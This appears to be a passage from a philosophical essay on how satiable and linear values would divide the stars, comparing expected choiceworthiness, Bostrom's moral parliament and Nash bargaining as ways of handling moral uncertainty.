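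Care for one's family has a similar scale, but the share has to last. *Stratified Utopia* considers letting everyday values control everything for a million years, after which other values would take over everywhere, including Earth. People's children and grandchildren would be safe, but their later descendants would not, so the essay favours a small region that everyday values keep for good. Like a guaranteed income, care for descendants stops being satiable if the number of people keeps growing. If each person gets one star, a population of eight billion would fill 10^20 stars after doubling 34 times.

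Attachment to a particular place levels off most clearly. There is only one Jerusalem, one Mecca and one Ganges, and *Stratified Utopia* notes that a simulation or an equivalent site elsewhere would not satisfy the people who hold them sacred. These places make up practically none of the total resources, but people can still want the same one. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is a real case of the two religions that want the same hill. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built there, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make room for it.

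### Nature, culture and rights

People who want to protect the Earth's wildlife need one planet and its sunlight. Whether their concern levels off there depends on whether they want to keep what exists or to have more of it. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, discuss several relevant arguments, including one from the philosopher Elliott Sober. He argues that if environmentalists valued only the diversity of species, losing a few out of many would hardly matter to them, yet some worry a great deal about every extinction.

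Neil Levy made the same point about cultures. He imagined a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. Many people would regret the loss of the minority culture, even if its former members were better off and plenty of other cultures remained. Concerns like these are about each existing species or culture, so they level off once all of them are safe. Giving ten thousand cultures a star system each would use one part in 10^16 of the stars.

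A wish to create new species or cultures has no such limit. Joachim Boldt, whom Baum and Owe also discuss, argues that awe at the variety of life is a reason to protect existing species but not to engineer new ones, while a sense of kinship among living things could support both. Two conservationists who agree completely about what to protect on Earth could therefore want very different amounts of the resources beyond it.

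Some environmentalists might want nearly all of the cosmos preserved. *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought, describes a view on which widespread settlement of other star systems would be a moral catastrophe, and most of the accessible cosmos should remain a nature preserve permanently. If every settled star counts as an equal loss, value on this view is linear in the number of stars left unsettled.

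Rights and prohibitions are hard to treat as claims to a share of resources. Someone who believes they must never kill an innocent person can comply without owning any stars. But many people also want everyone else to respect rights, and such a rule applies wherever others use their shares. Suppose that a ban on forced labour by digital minds made every galaxy 1% less productive. The happiness party would lose as much as if it had given up 10^18 stars, even though the ban's supporters had not asked for any stars. If people want to minimise the number of violations, the stakes also double whenever the number of people with rights doubles.

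### Utilitarian and perfectionist views

Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example of a linear view. Forethought calculates in *No Easy Eutopia* that, on this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, but on their view a second galaxy of equally happy people still adds as much value as the first.

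Even total utilitarians might value extra resources less and less. A civilisation might have a tiny chance of producing infinite value, or it might cooperate with civilisations it can never contact by reasoning about what they would do in return. In either case it would try the most promising approaches first, so later resources would add less. Forethought raises these possibilities in a footnote and is unsure they make much difference. If resources can produce infinite value, a utilitarian may still want as much infinite value as possible.

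Average utilitarianism levels off early if humanity is alone. Tarsney and Thomas give the example of ten billion people who each have a wellbeing of 1. Improving all their lives raises the average to 2, but adding new people with a wellbeing of 1.5 can never raise the average to 1.5, however many galaxies they fill.

Perfectionists value excellence, such as great art, knowledge and achievement. Some forms of excellence need to happen only once. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) gives the examples of Michelangelo's *David*, which seems worth more than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole, which seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. A perfectionist who cares about such firsts needs enough resources to accomplish each thing once, whereas one who wants as many accomplished lives as possible values resources linearly. Knowledge may be an intermediate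 case. If each discovery takes twice the resources of the one before, the number of discoveries grows with the logarithm of the resources, and a perfectionist who values resources logarithmically needs far more than a tiny share.

### Suffering and status

An empty universe would fully satisfy someone who cares only about preventing suffering. Such a person needs resources of their own only to relieve suffering that already exists, which on Earth would take a minute share. But they also care about what happens in everyone else's shares, and there the possible harm grows with the number of settled stars. If one star in a million were home to miserable lives, there would be 10^14 such stars. People with this view would therefore bargain mainly for conditions on how others use their resources, or would oppose settlement altogether. (Whether happy lives could make up for the miserable ones depends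 on how a view adds up goods and bads.)

The desire for status never levels off for everyone at once. Someone who wants more galaxies than a rival is satisfied with two if the rival has one, but not with a million if the rival has two million. *Stratified Utopia* gives two reasons why this desire might not use up many stars. People show off with things that are expensive rather than large, and land near Earth would be scarcer and more expensive than distant galaxies. Competition for galaxies would also use up both rivals' resources without changing who was ahead, so they would have a reason to agree on a limit. If each gave up 99% of their galaxies, the ranking would stay the same.

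### Two arguments for linear value

Several of these values have both a satiable and a linear version. Two general arguments favour the linear version, at least for values about how well the world as a whole is going.

One argument starts from separability, the principle that people whom a choice does not affect should make no difference to which option is better. If filling a galaxy with happy people is better than leaving it empty, it would be strange for this to depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on how many aliens live happily somewhere else. Forethought relies on a result by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson. Among views that satisfy some standard technical axioms, only those that are linear in population size, at a given level of wellbeing, are separable. Intuitively, if a galaxy's contribution does not depend on the others, the ten-billionth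 galaxy must add as much as the first.

The result concerns how a view ranks outcomes, but utilities in a bargain must also represent people's attitudes to gambles. Let T be total wellbeing and k a positive constant. The functions T and 1 − e^(−T/k) rank all certain outcomes the same way, because both rise with T, but they can rank gambles differently. The second function levels off, as the saturating value did. It also respects separability when outcomes are uncertain. An unaffected population with total wellbeing B multiplies every difference in value by the same factor, e^(−B/k), so it cannot change which option is better.

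A person can therefore accept separability and still have a value that levels off, but they must then be extremely cautious on other people's behalf. Suppose a coin toss would either give everyone three units of wellbeing or take one unit from everyone, so that each person gains one unit on average. If the population is large compared with k, someone who follows the second function must refuse the bet, even if every person affected would like to take it.

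The other argument, local linearity, is that bounded views usually become almost linear if the universe already contains a vast amount of value. The saturating function was an exception, and the argument also doesn't apply to values with a limited object. For example, the Earth party cares just as much about the Earth even if aliens have flourishing planets of their own.

Even where the argument applies, it works only if the background population is enormous. Tarsney and Thomas argue that this population, the beings whom our choices do not affect, is at least much larger than the present human population, partly because quintillions of insects and other animals are alive at any time. That is enough to change what average utilitarians should think about human extinction, but not necessarily enough to make their view linear over all the accessible resources.

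If N unaffected beings exist, adding N happier ones gives average utilitarians half of the possible improvement. Suppose that 10^27 animals have ever lived and that each counts as much as a person. By Bostrom's biological estimate, the accessible resources could support 10^35 people, so adding 10^27 people would take only one part in 10^8 of those resources. The share would be even smaller if animals counted for less, though Tarsney and Thomas argue against giving them less weight. Average utilitarianism could be nearly linear in resources over the whole range only if far more beings existed elsewhere in the universe. The universe may well be big enough to contain that many, but nobody has observed any.

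### Variety and the Saturation View

People who value variety have to reject separability, because whether a new life adds variety depends on which lives already exist. Baum and Owe test their intuitions by imagining that the universe is about to be destroyed and only one capsule will survive. They would rather fill it with a cup, a ball and a shoe than with three cups, and they think each extra cup would add less than the one before. However, they also lean towards the view that more diversity is better no matter how much there already is, as long as nothing else is lost. On this view, value levels off only when the additions are copies of what already exists.

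Baum and Owe also consider how much diversity matters compared with other values. If a genie offered to rearrange the whole cosmos, one of them would use diversity only to break ties, and the other would give up a little of another value, such as wellbeing, for more diversity. These are two people's tentative intuitions, but under either one, a person who valued both total wellbeing and diversity would still be close to linear.

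The Saturation View gives variety a much larger role. It starts by observing that, for a total utilitarian, the best future probably consists of the most efficient kind of happy life, copied as many times as physics allows. Forethought considers this future impoverished and proposes a different way to add up value.

Every possible kind of experience can be pictured as a point on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds intensity to its own point and to nearby points, in proportion to how good it is. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling then converts the intensity at each point into value, and these values add up to the value of the world. Bad experiences have their own map, and in the default version their total counts against the good in the same way.

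Forethought illustrates this with a map of nine cells arranged in a square. An experience spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and the adjoining ones. A cell with intensity x is worth x/(x + 1), so no cell can be worth more than 1. The central cell holds barely good experiences, and the eight outer cells hold better ones. The table applies these rules to two worlds with equal total wellbeing. In one, every experience is of the same kind, whose cell is in the middle of an edge, so its intensity spreads over six cells. In the other, the eight better kinds of experience are present in equal amounts.

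| Total wellbeing | Value with one kind | Value with eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 600 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Ceiling | 6 | 9 |

Increasing 60 units of one kind of experience tenfold adds less than half a point, while spreading the original 60 units over eight kinds adds more than two points.

The ceiling has other advantages. Total utilitarianism leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The Saturation View avoids this if barely good experiences can reach only a small part of the map. It also avoids fanaticism, in which tiny chances of enormous stakes control a decision, because a one-in-a-billion chance can never be worth more than a billionth of the whole range of value. And it assigns a definite value to infinite worlds, where total wellbeing may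 be undefined. Forethought admits that it included some of the structure, such as the limit on barely good experiences, partly because it gives these results.

Forethought considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest objection to the view. If the badness of suffering levels off too, then in a world that already contains enough suffering of some kind, adding any amount of the same kind can matter less than adding one barely good life. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. Counting suffering linearly would remove the problem, but it would bring fanaticism back, since tiny chances of vast suffering could then outweigh everything else.

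Even if value has a ceiling, a tiny share of resources may not be enough. Forethought prefers a version in which value grows almost linearly until there are extremely many near-copies of an experience. As an illustration, it suggests that one kind of experience might need 10^36 copies to get halfway to its ceiling, and that a nearly perfect world would contain 10^24 kinds. Ignoring overlap between kinds, these figures imply that it would take 10^60 experiences to bring total value halfway to its ceiling.

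If an experience lasts one second, Bostrom's 10^35 biological lives contain about 3 × 10^44 experiences, and the view is linear in practice. His 10^58 digital lives would contain about 3 × 10^67, so three parts in 10^8 of the resources would be enough to get halfway. The view could therefore be among the easiest or the hardest to satisfy, depending on numbers that nobody knows.

Other civilisations would matter only if their experiences resembled ours. But an infinite universe might already contain every kind of experience in unlimited quantity. If it does, then on the simplest version of the view, nothing humans did could make the world any better.

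### What people want once they are rich

Most people hold several values, and which one they mostly spend on depends on how rich they are. Economists call preferences quasilinear if they combine a linear want with others that have diminishing returns. The buyer of basic goods and simulated selves described earlier has such preferences. With $300, this person spends everything on basics and looks easy to satisfy. With the same values and $10,000, the person spends 4% on basics and the rest on simulations, and with $1 million, only 0.04% on basics.

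Forethought accepts that great wealth will probably raise the share that people spend on others, but doubts that most of it will go there. Most of a rich person's money goes to whichever want levels off most slowly. An optimist might expect that want to be altruism, since a rich person runs out of things to buy before the world runs out of people to help, but it could just as well be a desire to own galaxies as collector's items or to see ever more shrines to oneself.

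The wealth effect describes where a person's next dollar goes, not how satisfied they are. Suppose a tiny share of the universe secures someone's comfort, family and home, which are together worth 99 points. They also have a linear want for more of the universe, which adds value in proportion to the amount owned, up to one point for all of it. With unlimited choice, this person would spend nearly everything on the linear want, but they would be 99% satisfied without it. A linear want makes a person hard to satisfy only if owning the whole universe would contribute a large part of their total points.

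### Reflection and selection

People's values may also change before anyone divides the stars. Forethought thinks that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could make linear views much more common. For example, *Stratified Utopia* suggests that a person who comes to see the world in terms of fundamental physics, where no place is special, may find it harder to care about one city more than its copy. Delegation could have a similar effect without changing anyone's values. If someone with modest wants tells an AI to make as much money as possible, the AI will pursue a linear goal on their behalf.

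But people choose how far to reflect. *Stratified Utopia* predicts that people who value something like protecting their family will resist any process of reflection that would weaken that value. People might even deliberately lock in their present values so that they don't end up competing for resources they do not currently want.

Selection could favour linear values even if nobody changed their mind. People who care about the distant future as much as the present have more reason to save. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough that its wealth grows at only 3%. After 500 years the first group is about 15,000 times richer. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition will eventually favour those who plan over very long periods. But an early division of the stars would leave little time for this. Patient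 people can also have many different aims, including selfish ones.

In its essay on moral public goods, Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to trade away most of their resources, because they prefer a secure holding near Earth to a larger one in distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy. People with linear values would accept the gamble and end up with most of the stars. The sellers would still get what they wanted, but the distribution of resources after such trades would be a poor guide to how many people held linear values beforehand.

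Bargaining also depends on which kinds of linear value are common. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were altruistic, one in ten of those with linear preferences would be, and the other nine would want just as many stars for other purposes.

### Evidence from how people behave

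People's choices today do not fit the wealth effect neatly. Forethought reports that people very rarely change how they divide their money between themselves and others when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. They seem to give a fixed fraction of their resources, regardless of how much good it does.

One model that produces this behaviour treats a person as two halves who bargain over a budget, one caring about personal goods and the other about shared ones. Suppose spending x on personal goods is worth x^a to the first half, and spending g on shared goods is worth g^b to the second, so that neither half is ever satisfied enough to leave the rest of the money to the other. A standard solution to such a bargain maximises the product x^a × g^b. The person then spends the fraction a/(a + b) of the budget on personal goods, however wealthy they are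 and however much a charity can achieve per dollar.

Giving by the very rich points in the same direction. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought adds that wealth correlates very little with the proportion people give. This could mean that people want to divide their resources in fixed proportions. It could equally reflect habit, social convention or ignorance about charities, or show that the slowest of the billionaires' preferences to level off is a selfish one.

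Introspection, by contrast, suggests that everyday values are satiable. *Stratified Utopia* describes imagining that the universe turns out to be ten times larger than expected, and reports that the part of the writer that enjoys weekend parties does not "leap for joy". Learning that it is a tenth of the expected size causes no grief either. But people think about the universe abstractly and about their own lives concretely, as the essay points out, so the same person might react differently to an actual offer of a galaxy. The test also does not distinguish satiable values from competitive ones. A person who cared only about outranking a neighbour would be just as indifferent to a larger universe, so long as both their shares grew in proportion.

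All this evidence comes from a narrow range of wealth. A person with $100 billion is ten million times richer than one with $10,000. People today use roughly 2,500 watts each, counting industry and transport. An equal share of the output of 10^20 stars would give everyone about 10^33 times as much. No donor today has been able to buy thousands of extra years of life, a copy of themselves or a galaxy, so we can't yet see whether their wants would level off at that scale.

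## Expected value and the moral parliament

In the opening example, a planner who maximised expected choiceworthiness (MEC) spared the Sun. The example assumed that filling every star with happiness was exactly as valuable on one theory as a flourishing Earth was on the other. That exchange rate doesn't come from either theory, and with a different one the planner would use up the Sun too.

### What MEC gives a satiable theory

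Suppose that a planner has credence p in a linear theory and 1 − p in a saturating theory with saturation scale s. If the saturating theory receives a share x of all resources, it scores 1 − e^(−x/s) and the linear theory scores 1 − x. Let K be the exchange rate, so that one unit of the linear theory's value counts as much as K units of the saturating theory's. Under MEC, the planner chooses x to maximise

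pK(1 − x) + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−x/s)).

Increasing x costs pK per unit of resources and gains ((1 − p)/s) × e^(−x/s). The gain shrinks as x grows, and the planner should stop when it equals the cost, at

x = s ln((1 − p)/(pKs)).

Once K reaches (1 − p)/(ps), the logarithm is zero or negative. Allocating even the first star to the linear theory then does more expected good, so the saturating theory gets none.

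The table applies the formula to a planner with equal credence in the two theories, a saturation scale of 10^-10 and 10^20 stars.

| Exchange rate K | Stars for the saturating theory | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 460 billion | almost 100% |
| 1 | 230 billion | almost 100% |
| 10^6 | 92 billion | 99.99% |
| 10^8 | 46 billion | 99% |
| 10^9 | 23 billion | 90% |
| 5 × 10^9 | 7 billion | 50% |
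| 10^10 or more | 0 | 0% |

The saturating theory loses one percentage point if K rises from 1 to a hundred million, and loses everything if K rises another hundredfold. The linear theory faces no similar risk. However small K is, the saturating theory gains little from having more than a few hundred billion stars, so the linear theory never loses a noticeable part of the universe to it.

MEC rarely divides resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that it justifies splitting a budget only if at least one theory has diminishing returns. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of Jane, who is choosing between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good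 when spent on deworming, and 40% credence in one on which the soup kitchens are five times better. If she spends d% of her money on deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, so under MEC she should give the soup kitchens nothing.

### Exchange rates and fanaticism

A natural way of comparing the theories gives an exchange rate much higher than 10^10. Suppose that a single life has the same value under both theories, and that the most value possible under the saturating theory is equal to that of ten billion lives. By Bostrom's biological estimate, the most possible under the linear theory is 10^35 lives, so K is 10^25. The saturating theory then gets a share only if the planner's credence in the linear theory is below about 10^-15, so a planner with a credence of one in a trillion would still give the linear theory all the resources.

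Maximising expected value can lead to fanaticism, in which a planner acts on a moral theory she has only a tiny credence in, because the stakes would be vast if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time. She spends nearly all her time and money on relieving insect suffering, although she is almost certain this achieves nothing. Her behaviour seems inappropriate to many people, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is always a mistake, or that a reasonable theory can avoid it.

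MacAskill and colleagues, who defend MEC, discuss a case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely bad. One percent of an infinite loss is still infinite, so MEC forbids the lie. If Doug also has some credence in a theory on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, MEC can no longer recommend anything.

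One suggestion is that Doug should give such theories zero credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject this because no evidence could then ever change his mind. Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. For example, there is some chance that going to church is the only way into an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, though they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one.

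MacAskill and colleagues also question the calculation's exchange rate, which makes saving a life equally good on both theories. If lying were instead equally bad on both, saving lives would matter infinitely more on utilitarianism than on absolutism, and lying would be Doug's best option under MEC. They find this comparison less natural, but a little credence in it is enough to make lying the right choice.

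The planner could likewise compare the two theories about the stars by equating the value of complete success, which makes K equal to 1, rather than the value of a life. If the planner is unsure which comparison is right and averages over them, the result depends on which theory's units are held fixed. For example, the planner might think that K is equally likely to be 1 or 10^25. In the saturating theory's units, the average K is 5 × 10^24, and the saturating theory gets nothing. In the linear theory's units, complete success for the saturating theory is worth either 1 or 10^-25. The average is about 0.5, which is equivalent to a K of 2, and the saturating theory gets 223 billion stars.

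For theories that have no common measure, MacAskill and colleagues recommend scaling each one so that its values have the same variance across the options. If the options are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, this makes K equal to √(6s), or about 0.00002, and the saturating theory gets about 340 billion stars. It gets this many because almost every division satisfies it, so its values vary little and the scaling magnifies the differences. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that adding an option nobody would choose can change the variance and therefore the result, unless the planner counts only options that are serious candidates.

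### Bostrom's parliament

Another approach does without an exchange rate. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, Bostrom imagines each moral theory sending delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does whatever the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

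He gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. This person would mostly live selfishly but might donate some of their income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates would win that concession by giving up their influence on matters they consider less important.

Under ordinary majority rule, 90 egoists in a parliament of 100 would have no reason to bargain with the other ten delegates, because 51 votes would already give them absolute power. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe, mistakenly, that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of being chosen. This gives the egoists a reason to bargain with even a small minority. The parliament actually always takes the action with the most votes, so that bad luck never leads the person to do what only a few delegates wanted.

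### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea in more detail. Their preferred version works as follows:

1. Each theory receives delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, for example one for each percentage point.
2. The agent puts a motion to the parliament, using common sense to decide which choices deserve one and which options to list.
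3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options, or agree to support a compromise.
4. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion, believing that a lottery will decide and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes.
5. The option with the most votes wins.

In proportional chances voting, a lottery really decides the outcome. Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe this will happen but don't hold the lottery, because it could pick an option that almost everyone rejected. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't.

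Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two related versions, in which each theory's representative holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win.

| Version | What the delegates expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's parliament | A lottery | The action with the most votes wins |
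| Proportional chances voting as an ordinary voting system | A lottery | The lottery takes place |
| Newberry and Ord's parliament | A lottery | The option with the most votes wins |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues, with lottery tickets | A lottery | The lottery takes place, and any contracts bind the winner |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues, without randomising | A lottery | The agent takes the option that would have had the best chance in it |

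Newberry and Ord illustrate their model with Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare, 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. Under "my favourite theory", Kira would choose the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because it is the only dish that no delegate strongly objects to.

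That prediction is open to doubt. The 40 delegates who care only about human welfare rank the curry last, so they have no reason to vote for it unless they get something in return on another motion. The other 60 could outvote them, but half of those prefer the linguine. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example is not detailed enough for a formal verdict.

### Putting the stars to a vote

Dividing the stars has a clearer outcome. Suppose the planner has 60% credence in the linear theory and 40% in the saturating one, and so appoints 60 delegates for the linear theory and 40 for the saturating one. If each side votes to take everything, the delegates expect a lottery worth 0.6 to the linear side and 0.4 to the saturating side. The table compares this lottery with majority rule and with a deal that reserves 46 billion stars for the saturating theory.

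| Outcome | Linear theory | Saturating theory |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery without a deal | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Deal | 0.9999999995 | 0.99 |

Both sides greatly prefer the deal to the lottery, for the same reason the Earth party and the happiness party preferred an agreement to a contest. If everyone votes for the deal, it has a 100% chance of winning, so the outcome is the same whether or not the lottery is real.

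The exchange rate no longer affects the result. Multiplying every number in the linear theory's column by 10^25 would leave its delegates with the same choice, between nearly everything for certain and a 60% chance of it, and the same number of votes. This is why Newberry and Ord think the parliament resists fanaticism. Delegates can use their influence where they think the stakes are highest, but they can't gain more influence by claiming that every decision is high-stakes.

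A theory with very few delegates could also do well. If the planner had only one-in-a-million credence in the saturating theory, the linear delegates would still gain by offering it anything up to a millionth of the stars. That is 10^14 stars, far more than the 46 billion the theory needs to score 99%.

The parliament protects a minority less when neither theory is satiable. Suppose 60 delegates want all the stars for one linear purpose and 40 want them all for another. Dividing the stars 60–40 is worth as much to each side as the lottery, and no division is better for both, so the delegates have no positive reason to make a deal. If they all vote for their own purpose, the larger group takes everything. Believing in the lottery protects a minority only if some compromise is better than the lottery for both sides.

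Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 1 on one theory and 0.1 on another, a second option has these scores reversed, and a third scores 0.5 on both. Many people would choose the third, because each of the others is barely acceptable on one of the theories. MEC never ranks it first, whatever the credences and exchange rate. On a graph with one theory's score on each axis, options that MEC ranks equally lie on a straight line, and the compromise falls below the line that joins the two extremes.

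This argument is weak when one theory is satiable and the other is linear. A compromise then scores almost 1 on both theories, well above the line between the extremes, and MEC selects it at any exchange rate below the threshold. For dividing the stars, the parliament's main advantage is that it needs no exchange rate.

### Missing rules and the agenda

The range of possible deals is enormous. In the 60–40 case, the saturating delegates gain from any offer above about 5 billion stars, and the linear delegates gain from any deal in which they give up less than 40% of the universe. The voting rules don't determine where between these limits the delegates will settle. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, is one way to choose a deal.

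*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that tried to formalise the idea, quotes Bostrom's list of gaps in the model. He and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda, and they wanted to forbid blackmail but had not fully specified what that meant. Bostrom replied that people still know enough about real parliaments to draw some conclusions, such as that a view with more delegates will tend to have more influence. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the model might be as hard as working out the ideal form of government, but they consider this a challenge rather than a decisive objection.

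The moral parliament can be treated partly as a general framework in which other methods correspond to different rules. "My favourite theory" gives absolute power to the largest party. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) resembles a system in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, with no negotiation or tactical voting.

The agenda matters because delegates can trade only what is up for decision. For example, three theories might each have a third of the delegates and favor preserving a different star. Preserving a star has a value of 10 according to the theory that favors it and −1 according to each of the others. If the parliament considers each star separately, two-thirds of the delegates oppose every motion, and the outcome has a value of 0 according to every theory. If it considers the stars together, the delegates can agree to preserve all three, which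 has a value of 10 − 2 = 8 according to each theory. Voting separately therefore leads the agent to a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below another available sequence.

Newberry and Ord reply that the problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, and disappears if it settles a whole life's choices at once. But nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. They recommend using common sense about the size of each decision, which leaves some of the problem in place.

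When the parliament faces only one decision, the delegates have nothing to trade. A participant in the online discussion describes a deathbed choice between options A and B. One theory ranks A vastly below B, while a slightly more probable theory ranks A just above B. The parliament chooses A. Another participant suggests that the delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions will arise. They could then agree that the theory with more at stake will prevail.

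### Cycles

The parliament can also make choices that do not fit together. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The agent would therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, depending on which pair was available.

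Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they argue that a theory can hardly avoid fanaticism without it. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to factual uncertainty has at least one of three faults: it lets tiny chances of huge stakes dominate, it is too timid about such chances, or its choices can go in a circle like this one. MEC avoids the circle but is open to fanaticism.

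### Delegates who will not bargain

Some theories give their delegates no reason to make deals. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine an agent who could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. The agent has 10% credence in a theory on which pushing him is best and 90% in one on which it violates his rights. The first theory's delegates want the highest possible chance of a push and the second's want the lowest, so no compromise would help both.

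Here it matters whether the lottery is real. If it is, the agent has a 10% chance of having to kill George. Under Newberry and Ord's rules, the agent leaves him alone, as in the version without randomising. Kaczmarek and colleagues do not choose between their two versions. One author finds randomising plausible in this case, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

The delegates of a strict deontological theory, which forbids certain acts whatever the consequences, might always vote for the one right option and never trade. One participant in the online discussion points out that such a theory would control every decision if it had more than half of the delegates, but thinks the model could still be reasonable if no such theory had a majority. Another proposes that the parliament vote on complete courses of action. The deontological delegates would score each course 1 if it contained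 nothing forbidden and 0 otherwise, and they could then bargain over the acceptable ones. But if they accepted only one way of using the stars, they would still have no room to compromise.

Even delegates who are willing to bargain might prefer to get rid of their opponents. In the discussion's example, an AI that follows a parliament of values is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represents only its own values, and two workshops on the problem failed to find a voting system that reliably prevents this. One reply is that delegates who believe in the lottery have a reason to agree beforehand never to support such proposals, since any of them might be excluded. But its author thinks some delegates would refuse if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first.

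## Nash bargaining between moral theories

The rules of the moral parliament allow many possible deals, and bargaining theory offers several ways to choose one. The most common is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for people who can all gain from cooperating but disagree about how. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral theories without the parliament's voting.

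### How the model works

Each theory in which the planner has some credence is a player. Write p_i for the credence in theory i, u_i for an option's choiceworthiness according to that theory, and d_i for the theory's score at the disagreement point. The planner considers only options that leave every theory at or above its disagreement score, and chooses the one that maximises

(u_1 − d_1)^(p_1) × (u_2 − d_2)^(p_2) × … × (u_n − d_n)^(p_n).

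The options include gambles, which the model values at their average score on each theory.

Nash bargaining ranks deals by multiplying the theories' gains from each, which favours deals with even gains. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare a deal that gives each of two players a gain of 4 with one that gives them gains of 2 and 6. Both total 8, but 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12, so two players with equal weight should choose the even deal.

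Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

p_1 log(u_1 − d_1) + p_2 log(u_2 − d_2) + … + p_n log(u_n − d_n).

A logarithm rises whenever the number inside it does, so the same option maximises both expressions. The planner therefore still maximises a credence-weighted average, as under MEC, but of the logarithms of the gains. Doubling a theory's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 counts for as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1.

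The model needs no exchange rate between theories. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by 10^25 adds the same constant to every option's total, so their ranking does not change.

The Nash bargain also doesn't depend on how finely the planner divides theories. If the planner counts a theory with 60% credence as two identical theories with 30% each, their gains contribute g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6, as before. This isn't true of "my favourite theory", under which a planner with 60% credence in the happiness theory and 40% in the Earth theory would use up the Sun, but would spare it after counting the happiness theory as two theories with 30% each.

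Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the model with three options. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both. With a disagreement point of zero, the planner chooses B for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.9, the solution is a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B.

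If B were unavailable, the planner would choose A with a probability equal to the credence in the first theory. In the trolley case, where the two theories have 10% and 90% credence, the planner under the model would therefore have a 10% chance of pushing the man, the same as under a real lottery between the theories.

### The division of the stars

Suppose that the planner has credence p in the linear theory and q = 1 − p in a second theory, which receives a share x of the stars. The worst outcome for each theory is to receive nothing, which scores 0, and the disagreement point is zero for both. If the second theory is the saturating one, the planner maximises

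p log(1 − x) + q log(1 − e^(−x/s)).

Setting the rate of change to zero gives

x = s ln(1 + q(1 − x)/(ps)).

With equal credences and s = 10^-10, the logarithm is about 23, so the saturating theory receives a share of 2.3 × 10^-9, or 230 billion stars. This split achieves almost 100% of the maximum possible value under each theory.

The same method works for the other three functions. A logarithmic theory receives 4.8% of the stars and scores 87%, while the linear theory scores 95%. A square-root theory receives a third of the stars and scores 58%, while the linear theory scores 67%. If the second theory is also linear but values a different use of the stars, each theory receives half of them and scores 50%.

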